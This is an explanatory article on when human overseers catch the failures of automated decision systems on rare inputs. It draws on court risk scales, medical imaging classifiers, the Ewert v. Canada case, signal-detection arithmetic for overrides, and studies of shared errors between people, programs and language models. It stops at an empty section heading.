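# When human override catches failures of automated decision systems on rare inputs

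## What is a failure on a rare input, and what does overriding it take?

Automated decision systems are programs and scoring rules that help institutions decide which patient's X-ray needs a second look, which defendant can wait for trial at home, or which report of child neglect deserves a visit. A person, such as a doctor, judge or hotline screener, usually sees the system's output and makes the final decision. An *override* is a decision to act against that output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the purpose of such oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

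A system that learns from past cases tends to do well on the kinds of case that were common in its data. It can do badly on a *rare input*, a case of a kind that was scarce or absent in the data. A *rare subpopulation* is a small group of people who share a trait that makes them rare inputs. Whether a person who can override the system will catch its failures on rare inputs is an empirical question. It is complicated because there are several ways an output can be wrong and several ways a person can fail to correct it.

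### From a case to a recommendation

A *classifier* is a program that learns from past examples to assign a case to a category or give it a score. Each example pairs a set of recorded facts, x, with what happened in the end. (For an X-ray, the recorded facts are the brightness values of the pixels.) Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out what the best possible rule looks like. Suppose that a share q of the people with recorded facts x went on to miss their court date. Count the outcome as 1 for a missed date and 0 otherwise, and penalise a prediction p by its squared distance from the outcome. The average penalty for the group is then

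q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. So the best prediction for a person is the rate among people who look the same on paper, and everyone who looks the same on paper gets the same number. Real classifiers rarely have enough exact matches and have to borrow from similar cases, but that is the target.

A system usually turns a probability into a recommendation by comparing it with a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for programmers, explains this with a spam filter, where the developer picks a threshold and every email that scores above it goes into the spam folder. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a dangerous case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to flag any case with a probability of danger above 0.1.

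A model's output can go through several steps before it reaches the person who can override it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes these steps for a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which calls to investigate. One model estimates the chance that a child will end up in care outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. Each probability is converted to a whole number from 1 to 20, according to which twentieth of cases it falls in, and the screener sees the highest number across both models and all the children in the call. If any child scores 18 or more for placement outside the home, a "mandatory screen-in" label appears, and a screener who wants to drop the case needs a supervisor's approval.

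A *point scale* is much simpler. It is a fixed list of weighted items that add up to a risk score. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess made one for parole decisions in Illinois by marking 21 facts about each prisoner as 0 or 1 and adding them up. By Recht's account, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable marks offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Many American courts now use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which turns nine factors into separate scores for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. APPR, the organisation that supports courts in using the PSA, advises decision makers in *How the PSA Works* to pair the scores with a locally written table of release conditions. The sums are easy, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid staff to do them by hand, to avoid human error.

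People can inspect the weights on a point scale, which helps them spot mistakes, but the weights do not always come from data. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), experts wrote some scales from their own knowledge alone, and developers made others by rounding the weights of a statistical model.

### Four sources of failure

The rule that the best prediction is the rate among similar people also shows where predictions go wrong.

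A group may be scarce in the training data, so that its members get a rate that belongs to other people. Children make up less than 2% of the patients in public medical imaging datasets, according to Hua, Heller and colleagues, in *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?* Their share of real imaging examinations in the United States is about 4%, as AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets* reported. To see what this does, the team trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on adult chest X-rays and then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. False alarms were most frequent in children under two and fell steadily with age. A healthy infant's heart fills more of the chest than an adult's, which is probably a large part of the reason. (These were research models, not products.)

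A common category can contain a hidden subgroup. Under Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff sort defendants into three age brackets. The top bracket is "23 or older", so a man of 75 and a man of 24 get the same score on that item. Arrest rates fall with age, so the scale probably overstates the older man's risk. If one defendant in fifty is over 65, the scale could be wrong about every one of them and lose only two percentage points of overall accuracy.

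A system can also fail because a decisive fact never reaches it. PSA staff may not use anything that defendants report about themselves. When staff cannot establish whether an out-of-state charge is still pending, they leave it out of the score, although they may mention a recent or serious one to the court. The judge then has *private information*, meaning a relevant fact available to the person but not to the system. The line between a missing fact and a hidden subgroup is not sharp, since everyone with the same missing fact forms a subgroup. In practice, they differ because an analyst who thinks to look can find the over-65s in the data but cannot find a fact that nobody entered.

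Finally, the input may be corrupted. For a time in Allegheny County, database queries returned zeros where the true values were not zero, so some screeners in effect saw the correct score for a different family. Most of the resulting errors were small, but on a short point scale one wrong entry can matter a lot. ABC7 News reported on a San Francisco defendant whose nine-question form was marked "no" on the question about having served an earlier sentence. He had spent three months in jail, according to the broadcaster KPBS (2017), and the judge followed the score's recommendation and released him.

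Missing facts and entry errors are fairly common in court data. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, fitted simple decision trees to the bail rulings of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings could not be reproduced by any of the well-fitting trees. In a sample of these rulings checked against hearing records, every one traced back to an entry error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the dataset lacked. The trees were models of the magistrates, not a risk score in use, and the study doesn't show that these rulings were good. It does show that people in that courtroom regularly acted on facts that a program using the county's data would not have had.

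### Unusual cases and seldom-wrong systems

"Rare failure" can mean either a failure on a rare input or any failure by a system that is seldom wrong.

Rare inputs and rare failures do not always coincide. If a children's hospital used the heart classifier trained on adults, every patient would be a rare input, but failures would be common and the staff would soon learn to distrust it. The San Francisco form produced a rare failure on an ordinary input. "No" is an everyday answer in that box, and nothing about the case looked strange on paper.

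A person might cope well with rare inputs but badly with rare failures, because the two make different demands. A rare input can be easy to notice. A radiologist, for example, does not need to be vigilant to see that a patient is a baby. But when a system errs only once in a thousand cases, its user gets almost no practice at catching errors and goes long stretches in which checking turns up nothing. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring, and complacency, the habit of checking less because the system has usually been right, would make this worse. The hardest case is presumably a rare input that looks ordinary, given to a system that is nearly always right.

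### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example of a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. An observer who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg cuts the probability for this Friday to nearly zero.

Meehl gave the broken leg example in a book that argued for statistical rules. He compared clinicians with such rules on questions with a short list of possible answers, where both had the same data, and concluded that the rules were seldom worse and often much better. Later reviews agree. Recht cites one from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. Recht thinks the result is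 true almost by definition, because once everybody agrees to judge predictions by their average success, nobody can do better than to use the rate among similar cases. The broken leg does not contradict this, because in that example the person has data that the rule lacks.

Meehl warned that people too often think they have found a broken-leg case. A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on someone's plans for the evening is obvious without statistics. A clinician's feeling that "this one is different" is hard to verify, and its effect on the outcome is not obvious. In a 1957 article, Meehl wrote that a clinician should overrule the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. If a clinician claims to spot exceptions, he proposed counting how often the claims turn out right and ignoring them if the clinician does worse than the formula.

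Recht accepts the mathematics but still objects to giving the actuary the final word, because averages leave out things a doctor or judge may properly weigh for the individual, and because statistical rules become less accurate as the population changes. The second reason seems more important for rare inputs, since a changing population keeps producing kinds of cases that the old data did not contain. But it does not answer Meehl's challenge, because a person who overrides more often on the grounds that the rule is old still has to be right more often than the rule.

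### The four steps of an override

The broken leg is an easy case because Glotz's observer has no trouble with any of the four steps that a successful override requires.

1. **Notice that something is wrong.** Gaube and colleagues divide this further: the relevant cue has to be available, the person has to pick it up, and the person has to read it correctly. A judge who sees only a total score has no cue that one box on the form is wrong.
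2. **Know better.** A doctor may see that the patient is an infant and still misjudge the size of an infant's heart. A case that the person, judging alone, and the system both get wrong is a *shared error*, and no amount of independence on the person's part will fix it.
3. **Have the authority and time to act.** Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. A milder version is the Allegheny supervisor's approval, which permits the override and makes it more trouble. Output targets that reward quick acceptance use up the time.
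4. **Choose the right alternative.** When the only answers are yes and no, rejecting the wrong one settles the matter. A Harris County magistrate who decides against release on a personal bond still has to set a cash amount and decide on supervision conditions, and can get those wrong.

The steps multiply. Someone who clears each of them four times in five will correct only about two failures in five.

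Sterz and colleagues use moral philosophy to reach similar conditions. They say an overseer needs power over the outcome, adequate knowledge (including knowledge of which action would help), self-control and fitting intentions. This section doesn't count self-control and intentions as separate steps, but a lack of either can undo any of the four steps. A bored overseer fails to notice the error, and one who expects blame for departing from the score may notice it, know a better decision and still let the score stand.

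### Catches and false overrides

An override can also be a mistake, so a fair count needs four cells.

| | Person keeps the output | Person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output was wrong** | Missed failure | Caught failure, if the new decision is right |
| **Output was right** | Correct acceptance | False override |

The *catch rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the person overrides with a right answer. A *false override* is an override of an output that was right. Because right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, even a modest tendency towards false overrides can outweigh the benefit of the catches.

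Reporting the catch rate alone flatters the suspicious, since a person who overrides everything misses nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests in which people check AI-assisted work, and borrows a remedy from signal detection theory, the study of how well observers tell a signal from noise. Let H be the share of errors that the checker corrects and FA the share of true statements that the checker wrongly changes. Sensitivity is then

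d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. A checker who corrects 80% of errors and spoils 10% of true statements has a d′ of about 2.1. One who corrects 95% and spoils 60% has a d′ of about 1.4, and so catches more while being worse at telling right from wrong. Rare failures make even this hard to measure. If a test holds two errors and the checker finds both, H is 1 and the formula gives infinity, so the usual fix is to add half a hit and one error to the counts, which brings H down to 0.83.

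All of this assumes that someone can tell which outputs were wrong. A diagnosis is normally either right or wrong, and a biopsy or a later scan may show which. Predictions about behaviour are harder to check. If a defendant with a 10% risk of missing court does miss it, that doesn't show the score was wrong, and a prediction about a defendant held in jail can't be tested because the defendant has no chance to miss court. People may also depart from a recommendation without thinking the score was mistaken. An Allegheny screener may accept the estimate of risk and still decline to investigate because a colleague visited the family last month. The fault in that county's database let De-Arteaga and colleagues identify wrong scores directly, because they could recalculate the score that should have been on the screen and compare it with the one that was shown.

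## Where have classifiers failed on rare groups, and why was it missed?

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 patients for a disease, and 100 of them belong to a rare group. It is right for 95% of the other 9,900 patients and for 60% of the group. That makes 9,405 + 60 = 9,465 right answers, or 94.65%. If it did as well on the group as on everyone else, the figure would be 95%. So two in five members of the group get a wrong answer, and overall accuracy drops by only 0.35 percentage points. (In general, the drop is the group's share of the cases times the gap in accuracy, here 0.01 × 35.)

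Developers usually measure accuracy on a smaller test set. With 1,000 randomly chosen patients, chance typically moves overall accuracy by about 0.7 points either way, which is enough to hide a drop of 0.35 points. Measuring accuracy on the group separately is better, but the test set will contain only about ten of its members. If the classifier gets six of the ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the group runs from 26% to 88%. That result is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the problem is mild or disastrous. The classifier may also score well by chance. If its true accuracy on the group is 60%, it will get at least eight of the ten right about one time in six, and few testers would worry about a score that high.

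Testers who check small groups will get false alarms. If they check fifty groups of ten patients, and the true accuracy is 95% for every group, about four groups will still have eight or fewer correct results. Measuring accuracy on the rare group to within ten percentage points takes about 92 members, and a random test set would need about 9,200 patients to include that many. Testers can do these checks only if somebody recorded who belongs to each group.

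Accuracy is a poor measure for rare outcomes too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. But an AUC for the whole population, like accuracy, can hide poor performance on one group.

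### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which are hard to interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each recorded fact a single weight. Another method produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

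Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the project's goal was to use the prediction to decide whom to admit. An asthmatic sent home because of a low risk score would miss the intensive care that had made the score low.

This could have happened even if asthmatics were common in the data, because the rare input was an asthmatic who did not get aggressive treatment. Using the score would have created more such patients. A bigger test set of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatics in it would have received the same care and survived at the same high rate, so the test would have counted their low scores as correct.

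People noticed the failure because they could read the rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting, and the doctors worked out the likely explanation. The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients and never used the neural networks. The people who caught this near miss were reviewing a model before its release, not assessing an individual patient.

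Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, to fit a model that graphs the effect of each fact. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had not recognised the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. A readable model helps only if the reader notices the suspect pattern, and the asthma pattern is unusually easy to notice.

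A doctor could probably have caught the failure at the bedside in many cases, because doctors already regarded asthma as a serious risk factor and were admitting these patients without a score. But the score combined 46 facts, so a low score for an otherwise fit young patient with asthma would not have looked strange. The doctor might well have assumed that the score already accounted for asthma. It did, but asthma lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. A doctor who overrode the score would have protected one patient without learning that the model was also wrong about the other patients with asthma.

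### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier built on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist then looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain.

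A radiologist labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether the patient had a chest drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, apparently because it had learned, in part, to detect the drain. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The classifier did badly on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

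The same team found that a hip-fracture classifier with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994 did worse on two small groups of fractures. It detected 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist had labelled subtle. Those percentages imply that it missed about twelve fractures, around seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the fractures.

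Rarity alone does not explain these gaps. In a collection of bone X-rays, only 11% of the abnormal images contained metal hardware such as screws, yet the classifier scored higher on those (0.98) than overall (0.91), presumably because metal is easy to see. It scored lowest on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which appeared in 43% of the abnormal images. The signs of that disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal. A group seems most at risk when it is rare and also hard to see, badly labelled, or missing a shortcut that the classifier can use on other groups.

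A radiologist who reads an X-ray independently may well spot an untreated pneumothorax that the classifier missed. That would be a successful override, but a single disagreement would not reveal the drain's role in the error. To find the pattern, someone had to look at many errors together and know the right answer for each. Even then, the auditor had to notice it, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that audits can miss very rare groups on which a classifier fails very often. A radiologist may be less likely to catch a subtle fracture that the classifier missed, since whatever makes it hard for the classifier may also make it hard for a person.

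The team also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering images that the classifier represented in similar ways. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. On the bone X-rays, the clusters barely differed in the features that mattered.

### Newer models

The pneumonia networks date from the 1990s and the X-ray classifiers from the late 2010s. Hidden groups are still hard to find, even with better models. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that imaging systems can still do well on average but fail on medically important subsets, which often do not match the patient data developers have. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) describes testing on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US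 Food and Drug Administration, but what regulation can achieve is limited because developers can only test subsets that somebody has labelled.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why the automated alternatives can also miss failures. Programs that flag unusual inputs catch glaring outliers but can miss small differences in how a scanner took the image, even when those differences cause errors. Clustering relies on the classifier's internal representation of each image, but training tends to remove this kind of variation from that representation, so it may lack the information an auditor needs.

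*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* (2026) compared experienced intensive-care doctors with general-purpose AI models that accept images. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a reader gets right. On findings related to pneumothorax, the models averaged 0.500, which is no better than chance and is the score a model would get by answering "no" every time. The doctors averaged 0.773 on good-quality X-rays and, unexpectedly, 0.986 on poor ones. Very few positive cases remained after the split by quality, so this difference may be due to chance, and the study treats it as exploratory.

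This is evidence that the models failed on an uncommon finding, but we can learn little from it about hidden groups or specialised X-ray products. The heart classifiers that Hua and colleagues tested on children are a more direct example of failure on a group, and the researchers also found this failure by comparing many cases.

### Ewert v. Canada

Courts and prisons mostly use point scales. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the PSA, the commercial tool COMPAS and the widely used LSI-R in or near this category. The only machine-learned tool they could identify in real use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. A point scale can fail a small group for the same reasons a classifier can.

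Jeffrey Ewert is a Canadian prisoner serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. In his own account, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, the story begins in April 2000 with the user's manual for an early risk scale, which warned staff not to use the scale on Aboriginal offenders. Ewert knew that the prison service routinely used other scales on Indigenous prisoners, and he filed a complaint asking why the same warning did not apply to those scales.

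The case that followed concerned five tools: a 20-item psychopathy checklist called the PCL-R, two guides to the risk of violence, and two scales for sexual offenders, including the Static-99. All five add up scored items, some of which require an assessor's judgement. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The internal complaint took five years and the court cases another thirteen. During that time, Ewert obtained a 2003 email in which an official at the service's headquarters wrote that such measures inflated the risk ratings of Aboriginal offenders.

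In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled partly in Ewert's favour, by seven judges to two. The law required the service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders accurate. The service had known of the concerns since 2000. It had tested some other scales and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five, although it was feasible to do so. The majority declared that this broke the law and that the service had to do the research if it wanted to keep using the tools.

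The Court did not find that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Ewert's own expert witness thought cultural bias was likely but could not say whether it was slight or profound. The lower appeal court had rejected the claim because Ewert had not proved that the scores were wrong. The Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove this, because the prison service had a duty to check. It also rejected his constitutional claims and noted that an untested scale might just as well understate risk. The two dissenting judges thought the law required the prison service to keep accurate records of the scores, but not to test the scales behind them.

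Indigenous people were rare in the data used to build the tools, but not among offenders. Lee, Hanson and Blais (2019), in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, report that they make up about 4% of Canadian adults but more than 20% of offenders. Small numbers are therefore a weak excuse for missing the problem, since the prison service had enough Indigenous offenders and records to look for it, and its own staff suspected it.

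Lee and colleagues did some of the missing research by pooling five samples, three of which had 50 or fewer Indigenous men. According to Public Safety Canada's summary, the updated Static-99R ranked Indigenous men somewhat less well than White men over ten years (AUC 0.66 against 0.72). Its predicted rates of reoffending matched the actual rates, however, and the researchers judged it fit for use. A related scale, the Static-2002R, did worse, with an AUC of 0.61 for Indigenous men against 0.72 for White men, and it overestimated how often Indigenous men reoffended.

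The second result is based on 101 Indigenous men. If about a fifth of them reoffended, the margin of error on the AUC would be roughly 0.14 either way, wide enough to include both chance and the White men's score. An earlier study also got 0.61, but its samples partly overlapped with these. Hanson co-wrote both scales, though none of the three researchers earns royalties from them. So Ewert was right that nobody had checked. Lee and colleagues later checked only one of the tools from the case, in an updated version, and it performed reasonably well. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026) examines two other tools in Quebec's prisons.

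Someone reviewing Ewert's file alone might have noticed a problem, because his scores on the two halves of the PCL-R were far apart. He scored at the 100th percentile and later the 98th on the half that covers personality, but at the 51st and then the 61st on the half that covers past behaviour. The government's expert, who had more than forty years in the field, had never heard of such a gap.

But the file alone could not explain the gap. An explanation came from a 2013 study of many prisoners, in which the checklist's behaviour half predicted reoffending but its personality half did not. Ewert's lawyers argued that the checklist had therefore greatly overstated his risk. The pattern held for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners, however, which suggests a general weakness in the checklist more than a cultural bias. The staff who could have given the scores less weight kept using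 them in decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole.

### Small groups in American risk tools

In Pennington County, South Dakota, researchers checked the PSA against 4,570 cases from June 2018 to December 2021. Policy Research's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) rated the score for missing court poor, and the score for new arrests fair, at telling higher-risk from lower-risk defendants. Both scores worked better for white people than for Native Americans. The researchers began their study in 2023, five years after the first of these cases. In *Do Pretrial Risk Assessments Perform Equitably for All?* (2024), an interview published by Policy Research, the researcher Violette Cloud said that studies usually include very few Native American participants.

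Ursino (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the LSI-R*, found that among women in North Dakota, Native American women scored two points higher on the LSI-R, although their estimated probability of reoffending was 12% lower. The difference in reoffending was not statistically significant, so the two groups may have been equally likely to reoffend. Even then, the higher scores would be hard to justify. Homelessness and the lack of a college education both raised the score and were more common among the Native American women, which may explain the gap in scores.

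A judge could not have discovered failures like these by looking at one defendant at a time, because a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. If a score puts a group's risk of missing court at 10% and the true risk is 5%, someone would have to track the outcomes of about 240 released defendants with that score to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A judge may know something about a particular defendant that justifies an override, but that would correct an error about that defendant rather than the error in the group's estimated risk.

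Errors are easier to count in larger groups. Journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been misclassified as higher risk. Researchers still disagree about what this means. Critics say the comparison neglects differences in how often each group reoffends, while Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that race itself pushes the scores up. Both sides have data to work with, but a single county often has too few cases involving Native American defendants to make a similar comparison.

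## When can a second judge catch the first one's errors?

A doctor or judge who cannot know that a system fails on a whole group can still catch an individual failure if they reach a better answer than the system did. How often they can do so depends on how much their errors overlap with the system's.

### The chance that both are wrong

Let m be the share of cases that the system gets wrong, and h the share that the person gets wrong when judging alone. Then

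P(both wrong) = m × h + Cov

The chance that the system and the person both fail equals the product of their error rates plus the covariance of their errors. The covariance is zero when the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by the system doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the person. It is positive when the two tend to go wrong on the same cases, and negative when each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

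Two judges' error rates don't determine how often both are wrong on the same case. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two readers who are wrong 10% and 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases. If the better reader errs only where the other one does, both are wrong on 5%, ten times as many.

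The formula is elementary statistics, but its use for judging backups comes from software engineering. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the results vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working separately is not enough to make failures independent. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random, who never speak to each other, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

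P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in failure rates across inputs is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 90% of inputs each cause 1% of programs to fail, and the other 10% each cause 41% to fail. The average failure rate is 5%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. They actually fail together on about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many, and almost all of those are hard inputs.

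In this model, two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, because their programmers come from the same population and find the same things hard. A doctor and a classifier are less alike. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods and showed that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. The covariance can even be negative, which means the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. So a person could in principle be a very good backup for a classifier, but finding out requires measuring how often both fail on the same inputs.

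### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran a million more. Every test represented an unusual radar event, so the researchers estimated that a million tests equaled about twenty years of use.

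Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed. The reported statistics imply that there would have been about 126 tests with joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered only one of the two angles at which this happens. A common teacher probably doesn't explain this, since the shared faults turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the faults found in only one program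 and leave the shared ones. If that is also true of classifiers, the failures that a developer's checks miss would be the ones that people are worst at spotting.

Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, and they did not conclude that a second version is useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

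One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better ones could outvote it. But many agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting removed the unusual errors and left 419 failures in cases where programs with this mistake were in the majority.

### A doctor and a language model

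*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) applies the same reasoning to doctors who use large language models. In its worked example, a hypothetical hospital compares a clinician's unaided diagnoses with a model's on 1,000 cases.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 845 | 80 |
| **Model wrong** | 60 | 15 |

Of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), but the hospital finds 15. A correlation of only about 0.10 between the two sets of errors is enough to double the number of shared errors.

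Using their own judgement, the clinician could catch at most 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80%. If the clinician's errors had been independent of the model's, the maximum would have been about 90%, the clinician's own accuracy.

The ceiling for a rare group can be much lower than the overall ceiling. Suppose a rare group contains 20 of the model's 75 errors, and 12 of the 15 that the clinician also makes. The clinician could then catch at most 8 of the group's 20 errors (40%), compared with 52 of the 55 errors for everyone else (95%) and 60 of the 75 overall (80%).

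An independent opinion is not enough to reach the ceiling. In the example, the clinician and the model disagree in 140 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them. A clinician who always stuck to their own view would catch all 60 of the model's catchable errors but make 80 false overrides, ending up with 95 errors instead of the model's 75. To improve on the model, the clinician has to know when to override it. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that physicians don't know how to use a prediction that conflicts with their own judgement. Amoei and colleagues would send such cases to a second clinician who took no part in the first decision.

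A second judge also needs to be accurate, even if its errors are independent of the first one's. An independent checker who was wrong in a quarter of all cases would share about 19 of the model's 75 errors, more than the clinician's 15. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they paired language models to check factual claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

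Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital make this count on its own patients before it adopts a model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer, a fixed version of the model gets the same information, and reviewers score both against a standard chosen in advance. The hospital might then reject a model if it and the clinicians share more than 1.2 times as many errors as would be expected if their errors were independent. Afterwards the hospital repeats the audit with clinicians using the model, because their errors can change once they see its advice.

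The main difficulty is sample size. At the error rates in the example, a pair with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The problem is worse for a rare group, because only a handful of those cases come from it. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count for its own clinicians and a language model.

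### Why most overrides of a good system are wrong

So far the system has been wrong fairly often. Suppose instead that it fails in 10 of 1,000 cases, and that the person overseeing it catches 80% of the failures and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs. This overseer is skilled, with a d′ of about 2.5.

The person catches 8 of the 10 failures but also overrules about 50 of the 990 correct outputs (0.05 × 990 = 49.5). About 14% of their overrides (8 of roughly 58) are therefore right.

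If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this person does more harm than good, because the system alone would have made 10 errors and the two together make about 52. To break even, the person would have to cut false overrides from 5% to about 0.8%. But the costs are rarely equal. Overriding pays when

(failures caught) × (cost of a missed failure) > (false overrides) × (cost of a false override)

For overrides to be worthwhile here, 8 × the harm of a missed failure must exceed 49.5 × the harm of a false override, so a missed failure has to be more than about six times as bad. A radiologist's overrides easily meet this condition if a false override means an unnecessary second scan and a missed failure means an untreated collapsed lung. A judge's overrides may not meet it if a false override keeps someone in jail who would have come to court. When few overrides are correct, the case for them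 depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so the low share alone doesn't show that people should override less.

The arithmetic changes in a group where the system often fails. Suppose a group of 50 patients contains 20 wrong outputs, and the person catches only 40% of them while wrongly overriding 5% of the right ones. That gives 8 catches and 1.5 false overrides, so about 84% of the overrides are right. The person is worse at catching failures than before, but their overrides are far more reliable because a larger share of the outputs are wrong. This is a reason to be more sceptical of the system on rare inputs than on ordinary ones, as long as the person can tell which is which.

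### Do people and classifiers find the same cases hard?

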